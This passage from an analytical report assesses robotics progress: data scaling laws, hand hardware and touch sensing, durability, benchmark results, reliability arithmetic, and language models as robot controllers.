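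Learning by trial and error works best when a robot can detect whether it has succeeded. Early large projects focused on grasping because a gripper can detect whether it is holding something. One project collected more than 800,000 grasp attempts with at most 14 robots. Whether a bed is well made is harder for a robot to detect, so a person or another model must check the result.

Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages over four years. They drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out. Goldberg says the sorting data also helped Ambi teach its robots to stack packages, which is a rather different skill. He proposes that the industry expand this way, from one profitable task to related ones. But the most varied data would come from a general-purpose robot, which doesn't exist yet. Most factory robots don't help, because they repeat a few motions and their owners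 save little of the data.

### Do scaling laws hold for robots?

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its training data, size or computing power grows. For data, Generalist fits the form L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the error, D the amount of pretraining data and D_c a constant. Halving the error requires 2^(1/α) times as much data, but Generalist does not give the exponent α.

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) cites a data-scaling exponent of 0.076 for language models, which means that halving the error takes about 9,000 times as much data. For robots, it cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues with exponents between 0.446 and 0.844, which means that halving the error takes only 2.3 to 4.7 times as much. The comparison is too favorable to robots because it uses two different kinds of error. The language models' error is a failure to predict the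 next word, part of which no model can remove, while the robots' error concerns performance on a single physical task. The robot experiment also measures data by the number of different objects and environments, not by hours. Extra demonstrations in environments the robot already knew soon stopped helping.

Sartor and Thompson's analysis of 327 papers found that robots improve with scale faster than language models do, but only 13% of the papers varied scale and only one varied computing power. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of robot world models with up to 8 billion parameters, found that the scaling exponent changes as computing power grows. Forecasts that extend a straight line from small models may therefore be wrong about large ones.

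Forecasts depend on whether more data helps robots in unfamiliar conditions or only in familiar ones. The evidence that it helps in unfamiliar conditions is strongest for new objects and places. In a study by Lin and colleagues, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in environments absent from the training data. *UniWAM* (2026) compared models pretrained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data and found that performance in conditions outside the training data improved steadily with more data.

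The evidence that scale helps with new tasks is weaker. Generalist found that more pretraining lowered prediction error on a task it had withheld completely, and raised real-world success rates after 5.6 hours of training on the task being tested. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with seven billion kept improving. In blind trials by the Toyota Research Institute, a pretrained model needed three to five times less data to learn a task than a model trained from scratch, but its results were mixed without any training on the task. So far, scale has mostly reduced the amount of training robots need for a new task, but has not reliably eliminated it.

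Low prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will succeed at its task. In one benchmark study, the version of a model with the lowest error on held-out data did significantly worse at the task than the best version. Kadam and Parsa describe vision-language-action models that score almost perfectly on standard tests but fail after small changes to the scene.

The precision a task demands may also limit what robots can learn from demonstrations. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied simulated tasks that require great accuracy. *Physical AI* gives the study's fitted law as log N = m/(P − c) + n, where N is the number of demonstrations needed, P the permitted error, c the finest precision the system can reach, and m and n constants. If tightening the permitted error from 4 mm to 2 mm above c multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 10, going from 2 mm to 1 mm multiplies it by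 a further 100, and going from 1 mm to 0.5 mm by a further 10,000. Collecting more demonstrations soon becomes impractical. Adding a wrist camera helps more, because it lowers c.

### Spare computing power

If a lack of data is holding robots back, developers should have more computing power than they can use, and Epoch AI found signs of this. It estimated how much computation was used to train 26 models that had controlled real robots in manipulation tasks, and compared the largest of them with the largest AI models of all kinds. In August 2025, the trend in training computation for robot models was at about 1% of the trend for AI as a whole.

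Even that figure makes robotics training look larger than it is, because it includes the computation used to train the underlying language and vision models. The largest training effort specific to robots took about 10^23 operations, while the language model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as much. Epoch AI left out several important models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, because it couldn't estimate their computation closely enough. The comparison also predates the large human data sets of 2026.

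Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train the largest language models, so access to chips probably doesn't limit how much computation they use to train robot models. Epoch AI suggests that scarce data, and perhaps hardware, limits how much computation is worth using. If so, a sudden increase in useful data could bring fast progress, because the chips to train on it already exist.

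### Scale, engineering or better algorithms

Companies such as Generalist think that scaling is already working. Generalist's GEN-0 announcement has a section headed "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company also reports that GEN-1 learns a simple task from about an hour of robot data, and that GEN-1.5 can learn a new one from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. The company ran these tests itself on tasks it selected, and it acknowledges that GEN-1 does not master every task.

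Goldberg agrees that learning from data will eventually win but disagrees about when. In the meantime, he wants to combine learning with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", in which separate programs calculate joint angles, plan paths and filter noisy signals, and engineers can test or repair each one by itself. He attributes Ambi's success to this combination and says he has heard that the same is true of Waymo. Roboticists are split, and The Robot Report describes a companion paper in which researchers from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarize the debate.

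One of Goldberg's arguments is less convincing. He told 80,000 Hours that robots need unimaginably more examples because a sentence is a one-dimensional string drawn from perhaps 20,000 common words, whereas a hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways. With ten positions for each of the 20, a hand has 10^20 possible poses, and a movement is a sequence of many poses. But ten words chosen from 20,000 can form about 10^43 strings, and language models learned to write from a tiny fraction of them. Since most strings of words are nonsense and most hand poses are useless, the number of examples needed depends on how much regularity there is in the useful ones, which only experiments can show.

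His point about unfamiliar situations is stronger. He said that models do well when a new case falls within the range of those they have seen, and badly when it is far outside that range. This fits Toyota's mixed results without task-specific training.

Other researchers doubt that the volume of data is the right focus. SimVLA, a model with only half a billion parameters, matched far larger ones after its designers standardized the training procedure. They concluded that many reported advances are hard to separate from differences in procedure. *Teach and Grow* (2026) objects that existing scaling laws mostly describe learning before deployment and do not cover a robot that keeps acquiring skills on the job. An algorithm that learned as much per hour as a person does could make today's data sets more than sufficient, and trends in the hours of data collected would not predict its arrival.

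The disagreement affects both when jobs become automatable and in what order. On Goldberg's path, robots spread from one narrow task to the next, starting where customers will pay for an imperfect machine. If Generalist is right, each new model should make many tasks feasible at once, including some that nobody has yet built a business around.

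## Whether hands and bodies are good enough

More training data will help only if a robot's body can do the work and sense what the work requires. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that today's humanoids don't meet this condition and that investors are wasting a great deal of money training them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) instead thinks that hardware is "not the bottleneck" and that machines have mainly lacked a competent controller.

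The disagreement matters for timelines because software spreads much faster than hardware. Within days, a company can send a better model to every robot it has sold. To improve the hands, it has to design new parts, test them for wear and find suppliers who can make them.

### What a human hand provides

A human hand can move in roughly 20 to 27 independent ways, called degrees of freedom, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. A parallel-jaw gripper has one, because its two fingers can only move together and apart. Engineers developed it in the mid-1960s, and Brooks says it is still the dominant robot hand. Suction cups are the other common choice. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but in most of these hands many of the joints are linked and cannot move separately, so the number of joints overstates what the hand can do.

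The difference in touch is larger. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip on a wet glass before it falls. Muscles and tendons also sense how hard the hand is pulling or pushing. Brooks thinks no laboratory has yet built a robot hand with enough touch sensing for ordinary factory handwork.

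Skin is also soft, which limits the force from a small position error, and it heals. Robot designers can copy the softness, but soft materials wear out and a robot can't regrow them. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers with the strength, robustness and lifetime that industry needs.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded at speech recognition, image labeling and language by using huge amounts of data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into frequency bands, using techniques from telephone engineers who had worked out which parts of a signal a listener needs. People had been recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing long before anyone trained a network on them, but they have no comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

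Robots' training data therefore mostly leave out touch. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-known humanoid companies, said in 2025 that they would train their robots on video of people at work. Teleoperation adds little touch data, because operators feel almost nothing through the robot and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson's estimate that robots trained this way are precise to within 1 to 3 cm, which is enough for folding towels but not for threading a needle.

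He supports the argument with an experiment by Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took four times as long to light one.

The experiment shows that touch is very useful, but it doesn't show that dexterity is impossible without it. The woman had always handled things with feeling in her fingertips and had no time to relearn the task, yet she still lit the match. A robot as slow as she was could still be useful if it worked most of the day. Brooks replied to a reader that his argument was not about speed, and that current methods would not learn the tasks at all.

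Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far below what factory work or nursing requires. He added that a person without touch can't pull the right object out of a bag without seeing inside it.

A third reader objected that skeptics had once expected language models to fail for a similar reason, since the models had no contact with the things words describe. Brooks admits the models' success surprised him. But text is exactly what a language model has to produce, whereas a video of someone opening a jar doesn't directly show how hard they are gripping the lid. A model might infer some of this from how skin or a sponge deforms.

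Events since the essay have weakened its strongest claim. Brooks cited Holson's household challenges as examples of what humanoids would have to master, and Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed most of them, using a type of model that usually has no touch input. But these were demonstrations, and Brooks's forecasts are about products. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he repeats an older prediction that dexterous robot hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040 ("I hope!"). If "dexterous" means close to human, hands would have to improve quickly in the late 2030s for both predictions to come true.

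### Wear and tear

Tesla, which is developing a humanoid called Optimus, has been unusually open about its hardware problems. On its second-quarter earnings call (Tesla, 2026), chief executive Elon Musk said Optimus would eventually be at least as dexterous as a person. He also warned that the robot must not break down at work, because somebody would have to carry out a 70 kg machine "like a body".

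Fred Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that on the next call, in October, an analyst asked which parts of the design were still changing. An Optimus engineer said that the hand was one of the hardest areas and that the custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk agreed that the hand was the main issue, since fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant use. He also said that Tesla had to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, reports from the same call that most of the other electromechanical design had settled.

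Musk gave a month as an example of an unacceptable lifetime, not as a measurement, but it shows how much durability matters. A hand that closes once every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes about 2.6 million times a year. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it wore out after 30 days, it would have done only $21,600 worth of work. The loss would be smaller if only the hands wore out and the owner could replace them. McKinsey recommends designing joints, or even whole limbs, to be replaced quickly. Worn fingers would then be a running cost, like truck tires.

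Similar evidence appeared a month before the October call. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relayed a report by The Information that the robot's hands were fragile and that suppliers could not maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla was not yet producing the version it plans to sell, which has to meet stricter durability standards.

Tesla has an incentive to present its hardware as nearly finished, so these admissions are credible. They are weaker evidence that hands are the main obstacle to automating physical work in general. Musk also listed the robot's AI as unsolved, and The Information reported that the units working in Tesla's factories were programmed for specific tasks. Tesla has also chosen a hand that is very difficult to build. A company that used two-fingered grippers would avoid many of these problems, but its robots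 couldn't do some of the tasks.

### Batteries and falls

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while McKinsey puts industrial shifts at eight to twelve hours, so a robot would need two to six full batteries to cover one shift. McKinsey calls the battery the main obstacle to longer working hours, but also describes packs that staff can swap in minutes and fast charging during breaks. Larger batteries would add weight, which limits how much they help, and packing more energy into the same weight increases the risk of overheating. For a robot that stays at one workbench, the simplest solution is a power cable.

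Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots are unsafe near people because of how they balance. Human legs are springy and store energy in their tendons from one step to the next. Today's humanoids have stiff legs and stay balanced with powerful motors that correct each wobble. If the correction fails, the robot falls with its legs moving fast, and its metal parts may hit anyone nearby.

The danger a humanoid robot poses grows much faster than its height. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks concludes that it takes eight times as much energy to move. That figure is too low for a fall, which releases energy equal to mgh, where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the distance the center of mass drops. Since h doubles as well, the energy rises 16-fold. A 70 kg robot whose center of mass drops 0.9 meters releases about 620 joules,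 compared with about 39 for an exact half-size copy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size robot while it walks.

Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit, which carries containers in Amazon warehouses, works in areas partly separated from people as a safety precaution. The ISO is developing a safety standard for humanoids that covers falls. A commenter on Brooks's essay who seems to work for Agility wrote that 24 months was a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely work outside an enclosure in industrial settings. Brooks replied that he doubted it would happen that soon.

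This objection applies only to legged robots. Brooks, whose company sells wheeled warehouse robots, expects later "humanoids" to have wheels and, often, grippers instead of five-fingered hands. Wheels work less well in home care, where a robot may have to climb stairs and then support a frail person's weight.

### The case that control is the scarcer thing

Binder points out that industrial arms have exceeded human arms in precision and force for more than half a century, but they could only follow scripts. Machines did much more when a person controlled them. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and later used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery.

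His other main example is the split-hook prosthesis, two rigid fingers worked by a cable. It has no sense of touch, yet amputees have used it to farm and weld. If people can do skilled work with such a crude hand, he argues, a sufficiently capable AI should manage with today's robot hands, which are better. Current robots fold laundry and assemble boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

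These examples are good evidence that skilled work doesn't always require a human hand, but weaker evidence about speed and cost. Remote manipulators were slow and, as Binder acknowledges, worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, as with radioactive material. People with a split hook can work without fingertips, but they still feel the load through the arm and often have a natural hand to help, so their success doesn't show that a robot could manage without any sense of force.

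Binder's strongest point is that work can change to suit the machines. Production requires so much dexterity partly because people designed it for workers with hands, and a robot arm can have a drill attached to it instead of gripping one. In a supporting example from Brooks's own essay, shippers have increasingly adopted soft packages that suction cups can pick up quickly, so the robots need less dexterity.

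Brooks and Binder disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Brooks criticizes the promise that humanoids will take over existing jobs without any changes to the workplace, while Binder describes an economy with factories redesigned around robots. Binder could be right about a new factory and Brooks about an old apartment or a hospital ward.

### Tests that could separate the two views

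The most direct test of a robot's body is to have skilled people teleoperate it and compare their performance with that of people using their own hands. If an operator can do a task through the robot, its body is good enough for that task, and any failure when it works autonomously is due to its control system. A poor result is harder to interpret because the cause may be delayed video or a lack of force feedback rather than the robot's hands.

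Some measurements come close to this test. In the EgoMimic project, people recorded only about a tenth as many demonstrations per hour by teleoperation as with their own hands. The robot's body could do the tasks, but only very slowly under human control. The interface may account for much of the delay, since Dyna's napkin-folding robot reportedly came much closer to a person's speed when it worked by itself. The tasks and robots were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

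When Weave's home laundry robot, Isaac 0, can't finish a fold, remote staff help by using the robot's own arms, so its hardware must be adequate for at least some of those folds. Better training can also improve the performance of existing robots, as Physical Intelligence's RECAP method did. These results favor Binder, but developers chose the tasks partly because simple grippers can do them.

A fairer test of Brooks's view would use tasks that depend on touch, such as finding a key in a full pocket. Researchers could train the same model once with touch sensors on and once with them off, then compare the success rates. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has built equipment that could collect the data. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm from their own, feels the forces on the robot hand's joints, and records what its touch sensors detect.

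None of these experiments would show how long a hand lasts. If a worker's year is 2,000 hours, showing that a hand can survive five such years means running it for 10,000 hours, or 500 days at 20 hours a day. Testing a hundred hands at once would give a better estimate of how often they fail, but the test would still take 500 days unless engineers found a reliable way to wear the hands out faster.

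## What robots can do, and how fast they have improved

Two competitions in 2015 are a useful starting point for measuring progress because each gave every robot the same tasks and scored them in public. In the Amazon Picking Challenge, 26 teams built robots to take 12 listed items from a warehouse shelf within 20 minutes. The winning robot, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten. The organizers estimated that the best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time, while a person could pick about 400 with hardly any errors.

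The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, tested robots for disaster response. They had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, turning a valve and climbing stairs. Three of the 23 teams finished all eight, and the winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took about 44 minutes. People guided the robots over a deliberately poor connection, so the contest is weak evidence of how well robots work on their own.

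Warehouse picking has improved a lot since then. Amazon's Vulcan robot works at close to human speed, and roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such systems above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. That is at least a 16-fold drop in the failure rate in about ten years, although companies can arrange a warehouse to suit the robot, which the contestants could not do.

### From a robot hand to general models

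In 2019 OpenAI showed a five-fingered robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. The neural network that moved the fingers had learned entirely in simulation, with the equivalent of 13,000 years of practice. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the cube needed 15 face rotations and in 20% when it needed 26. If every rotation was equally likely to fail, the hand completed roughly 94% to 97% of them, which was not enough to solve a badly scrambled cube reliably.

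Google then tried to teach one model many tasks. It trained RT-1, announced in December 2022, on 130,000 demonstrations recorded on 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 carried out 97% of the instructions it had been trained on and 76% of new ones. RT-2, a much larger vision-language-action model, followed in July 2023. It succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 32% for RT-1.

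*How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics, after the 2020 language model that first did many tasks without being trained for each one. Lee dates the first powerful coding agents to 2025, five years after GPT-3. The same interval after RT-2's release in 2023 would put their robotic equivalent in about 2028, but the analogy is loose because robot data is much scarcer than text.

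Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, was the leading general robot model in October 2024. In December 2025, the company tested a later version on Benjie Holson's household challenges, known as the Robot Olympics. The robots completed the hardest task in three of the five categories and the second-hardest in the other two, where their hardware made the hardest task impossible. One of those tasks required turning a shirt sleeve the right way out, and Physical Intelligence says its gripper was too wide to fit inside. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through the average task.

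Those results required separate training for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a single model that matched the company's earlier specialist models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. There is also strong evidence that the model's skills can transfer to a different robot. It folded T-shirts with a heavy industrial two-armed robot for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Teleoperators with an average of 375 hours' experience did about equally well when they first tried the task on that robot.

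The evidence for transfer to new tasks is weaker. Told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a robot running π0.7 made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The task was also not entirely new, since the model's developer later found two recordings of robots closing air fryers in the training data.

In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers. One early partner uses them to run a wheel loader in Utah that fills dump trucks with nobody in the loader's cab. The company wrote in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that real applications "are not easy" and that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each need a whole company to tackle them. Two weeks later, Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that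 the company had no revenue yet.

### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Companies choose which results to publish, so an outside assessment is valuable. Rivière and Denain graded fourteen tasks on a five-level scale, basing each grade on the best evidence from any type of robot.

| Level | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
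| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects precisely; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
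| Production deployment | Robots work commercially, with proven value and acceptable safety and quality | Picking items of varying weight and fragility; maneuvering underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage. Of the eleven tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had.

The ratings are low mostly because robots had not done some parts of the tasks. A robot at Berkeley could position planks for a shelf, but it handled only one type of plank, and a person drove all the screws. No general-purpose robot had tried to cook pasta or make a salad. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher with plates and glasses but not with forks. One research robot plugged in four types of rigid connector with a 100% success rate, taking 27 seconds for each, but no robot had tried to plug in the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the view is poor.

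The ratings also depend on how strictly the tasks are defined. To count as cooking, a robot had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, and to count as building furniture, it had to build a furniture model it had never trained on. With easier definitions, both tasks might have been rated a level higher, but an employer or a household would want roughly what the strict definitions require.

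Reliability varied widely across the laboratory tasks. Figure's humanoid sorted packages with a claimed 95% accuracy in an uncut one-hour video. ByteDance's robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time. A Google DeepMind robot tied laces in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task and 40% of attempts at a messy version.

Robots usually take three to ten times as long as a person, but some results fell outside that range. Figure's humanoid loaded a dishwasher about 40% more slowly than a person, and Physical Intelligence's robot took about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a household robot can work while its owner is out.

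Transfer, the ability to apply a skill to unfamiliar objects and places, is considered the most important. The best evidence of it was in laundry and tidying, and included a Physical Intelligence robot that folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen. By contrast, a robot in one video turned its key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock.

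### Better reliability since February

In April 2026 Generalist reported that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks: servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor, GEN-0, averaged 64%, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. GEN-1 also folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. Some of its movements were faster than the human demonstrations it had learned from. These results show that general models can be very reliable at some simple jobs, but GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% on every task, and the results don't show how many jobs it can do that reliably.

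Success rates are much lower in unfamiliar homes. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that were new to it, on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% without Figure's data on human behavior. The difference is encouraging for companies that collect human data, but robots that leave nearly half their chores unfinished aren't ready to sell.

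Data from paying customers also helps. Weave found that its laundry robots needed half as many interventions per load and had 42% fewer repeated missed grasps when Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings in pretraining.

### From one success to a full shift

Most physical jobs consist of many steps, and one failed step can spoil the rest, so the calculation for a basket of laundry also applies within a single task. If failures are independent and each step succeeds 98% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, which means one-twentieth as many mistakes, the task succeeds 98% of the time.

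A robot can also succeed more often by recovering from its mistakes. If it notices and corrects nine out of ten, a step that works 98% of the time effectively works 99.8% of the time, and the 20-step task succeeds 96% of the time. GEN-1 shows some of this ability. When it knocked a washer out of position, it sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again, and sometimes used its other hand.

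A robot has many chances to fail during a work shift. Suppose it does one task a minute for eight hours, or 480 tasks, and a person needs five minutes to fix each failure.

| Success rate per task | Failures per shift | Human help per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 52% (Robot Olympics average) | 230 | 19 hours |
| 95% (Figure's package sorting) | 24 | 2 hours |
| 99% (GEN-1's best tasks) | 5 | 24 minutes |
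| 99.9% (the best warehouse systems, possibly) | 0.5 | 2 to 3 minutes |

Robots that look equally impressive in videos could need very different amounts of human help. At a 52% success rate, a robot would need more than two full-time helpers, while at 99.9% one person could in principle look after about 200 robots.

How reliable a robot needs to be depends on how much harm its failures do. In a 24-hour test, Dyna's robot folded 99.4% of its napkins successfully, or about five failures in 850. Someone can refold those later without stopping the machine. Dyna's commercial towel folding produced about 2,000 rejects in three months, which laundries can probably tolerate. But a care robot that dropped one patient in a hundred would be unacceptable.

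A video of one success is very weak evidence of reliability. A robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Long, unbroken runs of successes are much better evidence. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer needs to see about 3,000 successes in a row, which takes 50 hours at one attempt per minute.

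The same standard applies to GEN-1's longest runs. The robot packed blocks 1,800 times without help, so its failure rate on that task is unlikely to be above about 0.17%. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row, so its failure rate there could be as high as 3.4%. Both estimates assume that Generalist didn't pick the best of several runs, and they don't apply to a different room or different shirts. Holson told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots might fail with a new table, different lighting or another sock, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

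He nevertheless shortened his forecast for home robots after seeing the results, from at least 15 years away to at least six. He didn't shorten it further because products take so long to become reliable. Waymo's cars, for example, were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

### Language models as robot controllers

General language models have recently made the fastest gains on tests of robot control. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reported that such models still completed at most 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when they directed a robot arm's movements themselves. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model with unusually good spatial reasoning. According to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026), an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes,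 and by its fifth attempt it had painted an impressive copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

Tests on real robots support the anecdote. In Ember-0, a benchmark run by the robotics company XDOF, a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 attempts, luck would normally shift the score by only a few percentage points. The new model also spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

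The models are still clumsy. In a simulated test called RoboColiseum, four leading language models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialized model at general manipulation, such as pouring and opening doors. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a model that recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly until somebody told it to hold the handles. In another test, Astra, working without a record of its earlier actions, picked up a block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it.

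Language models are also slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 decisions per second, while the language models they tested made fewer than one every two seconds. A language model can avoid this problem by supervising a faster controller. If that arrangement keeps improving, robots may need less specialized training data than the estimates based on language models suggest.

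### Whether there is a trend to extrapolate

Forecasters of AI's progress in software can use a trend measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In 2025, METR found that the length of the software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would take to complete it.

The same measure would be harder to interpret for robots. A person can thread a needle in seconds and push a cart for an hour, but the needle is much harder for a robot. Repetition also complicates the measure. Dyna's robot worked for 24 hours, but it was repeating a task of about a minute. Longer tasks require memory, which most robot models lack. Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system in March 2026 for tasks that take more than ten minutes.

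Shared tests are also difficult to build. AI researchers can grade an image classifier against a fixed set of labeled pictures, but a robot's actions change what it sees next, so a recording can't show whether it would have recovered from a mistake. The essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes two imperfect alternatives, simulations and real tests. Simulations often model physical contact inaccurately, and there are so many of them that a company can choose the ones where its model does best. Real tests are slow and expensive, partly because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. A robot's motors and sensors often affect the result more than its software does, so a score for one robot may not apply to another.

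*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a fair test requires. The benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones on three types of two-armed robot. For the real tasks, the lighting and camera positions are fixed, and staff use a transparent image of the original layout to return each object to its starting place. Three people score every trial without knowing which model they are watching. Even so, each model gets only ten attempts per task. If it succeeds in five, its true success rate could be from about 19% to 81%, so the results are informative only when averaged over many tasks.

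Comparing models in pairs takes fewer resources. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the work across many laboratories, where volunteers run two models and judge which did better. This allows varied tasks, but it can be manipulated. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as judges and then often failed to finish the comparisons assigned to them. Simulation can serve as a check, since NVIDIA found that its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, ranked models in much the same order as RoboArena.

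Measures of how good robots are can differ even when the rankings agree. The best scores on recent tests range from 12% to 76%. The figures for BEHAVIOR, a Stanford challenge, come from its *Challenge Leaderboard*, and those for RoboDojo come from 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

| Test | Setting | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR (November 2025) | Simulated household tasks | 12.4% |
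| RoboDojo (December 2026) | Simulated two-armed robot | 36% |
| Ember-0 (November 2026) | Real two-armed robot | 41% |
| Helix 2.5 trial (September 2026) | 30 unfamiliar real homes | 56% |
| RoboColiseum (October 2026) | Simulation, language models only | 76% |

The widely quoted statistic that robots fail 88% of household tasks probably comes from the BEHAVIOR result. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) took the figure from Stanford's AI Index, and the best BEHAVIOR team failed almost exactly that share of tasks. If BEHAVIOR is the source, the statistic describes simulated robots and predates all the 2026 models.

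At the other extreme, a new test can be too hard to measure progress. Robots' Last Exam, published in November 2026, uses ten real workplace scenarios, such as making coffee and milk tea. GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation in the test, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) estimates a trend across many benchmarks by rating models on their odds of outscoring π0 on the same test. The best model's odds doubled about every five months over two years, but about every five weeks from September 2026, and reached roughly 100 to 1 in November. Those odds don't mean that robots have become 100 times more useful. π0 is also a weak baseline by now, having completed only 27 of 420 attempts in one part of RoboLab.

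Playground's count of mastered tasks is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. The acceleration is real, but it depends heavily on two language models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days apart and account for nearly three-quarters of the index's gain since August. Models built specifically for robots have stayed on the slower trend. The two language models do far better than their coding scores would predict, so Playground suspects that AI companies have begun training their language models for robot control. If so, part of the jump may be a one-time gain from introducing that training.

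The forecast depends heavily on which period's pace continues. On RoboDojo's real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Playground calculates that the model would complete about nine in ten within a year at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the two-year pace. Progress was slower still in the year before the jump, from August 2025 to August 2026, when the odds of success rose 2.4-fold, doubling every nine and a half months.

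## How fast robots could be manufactured

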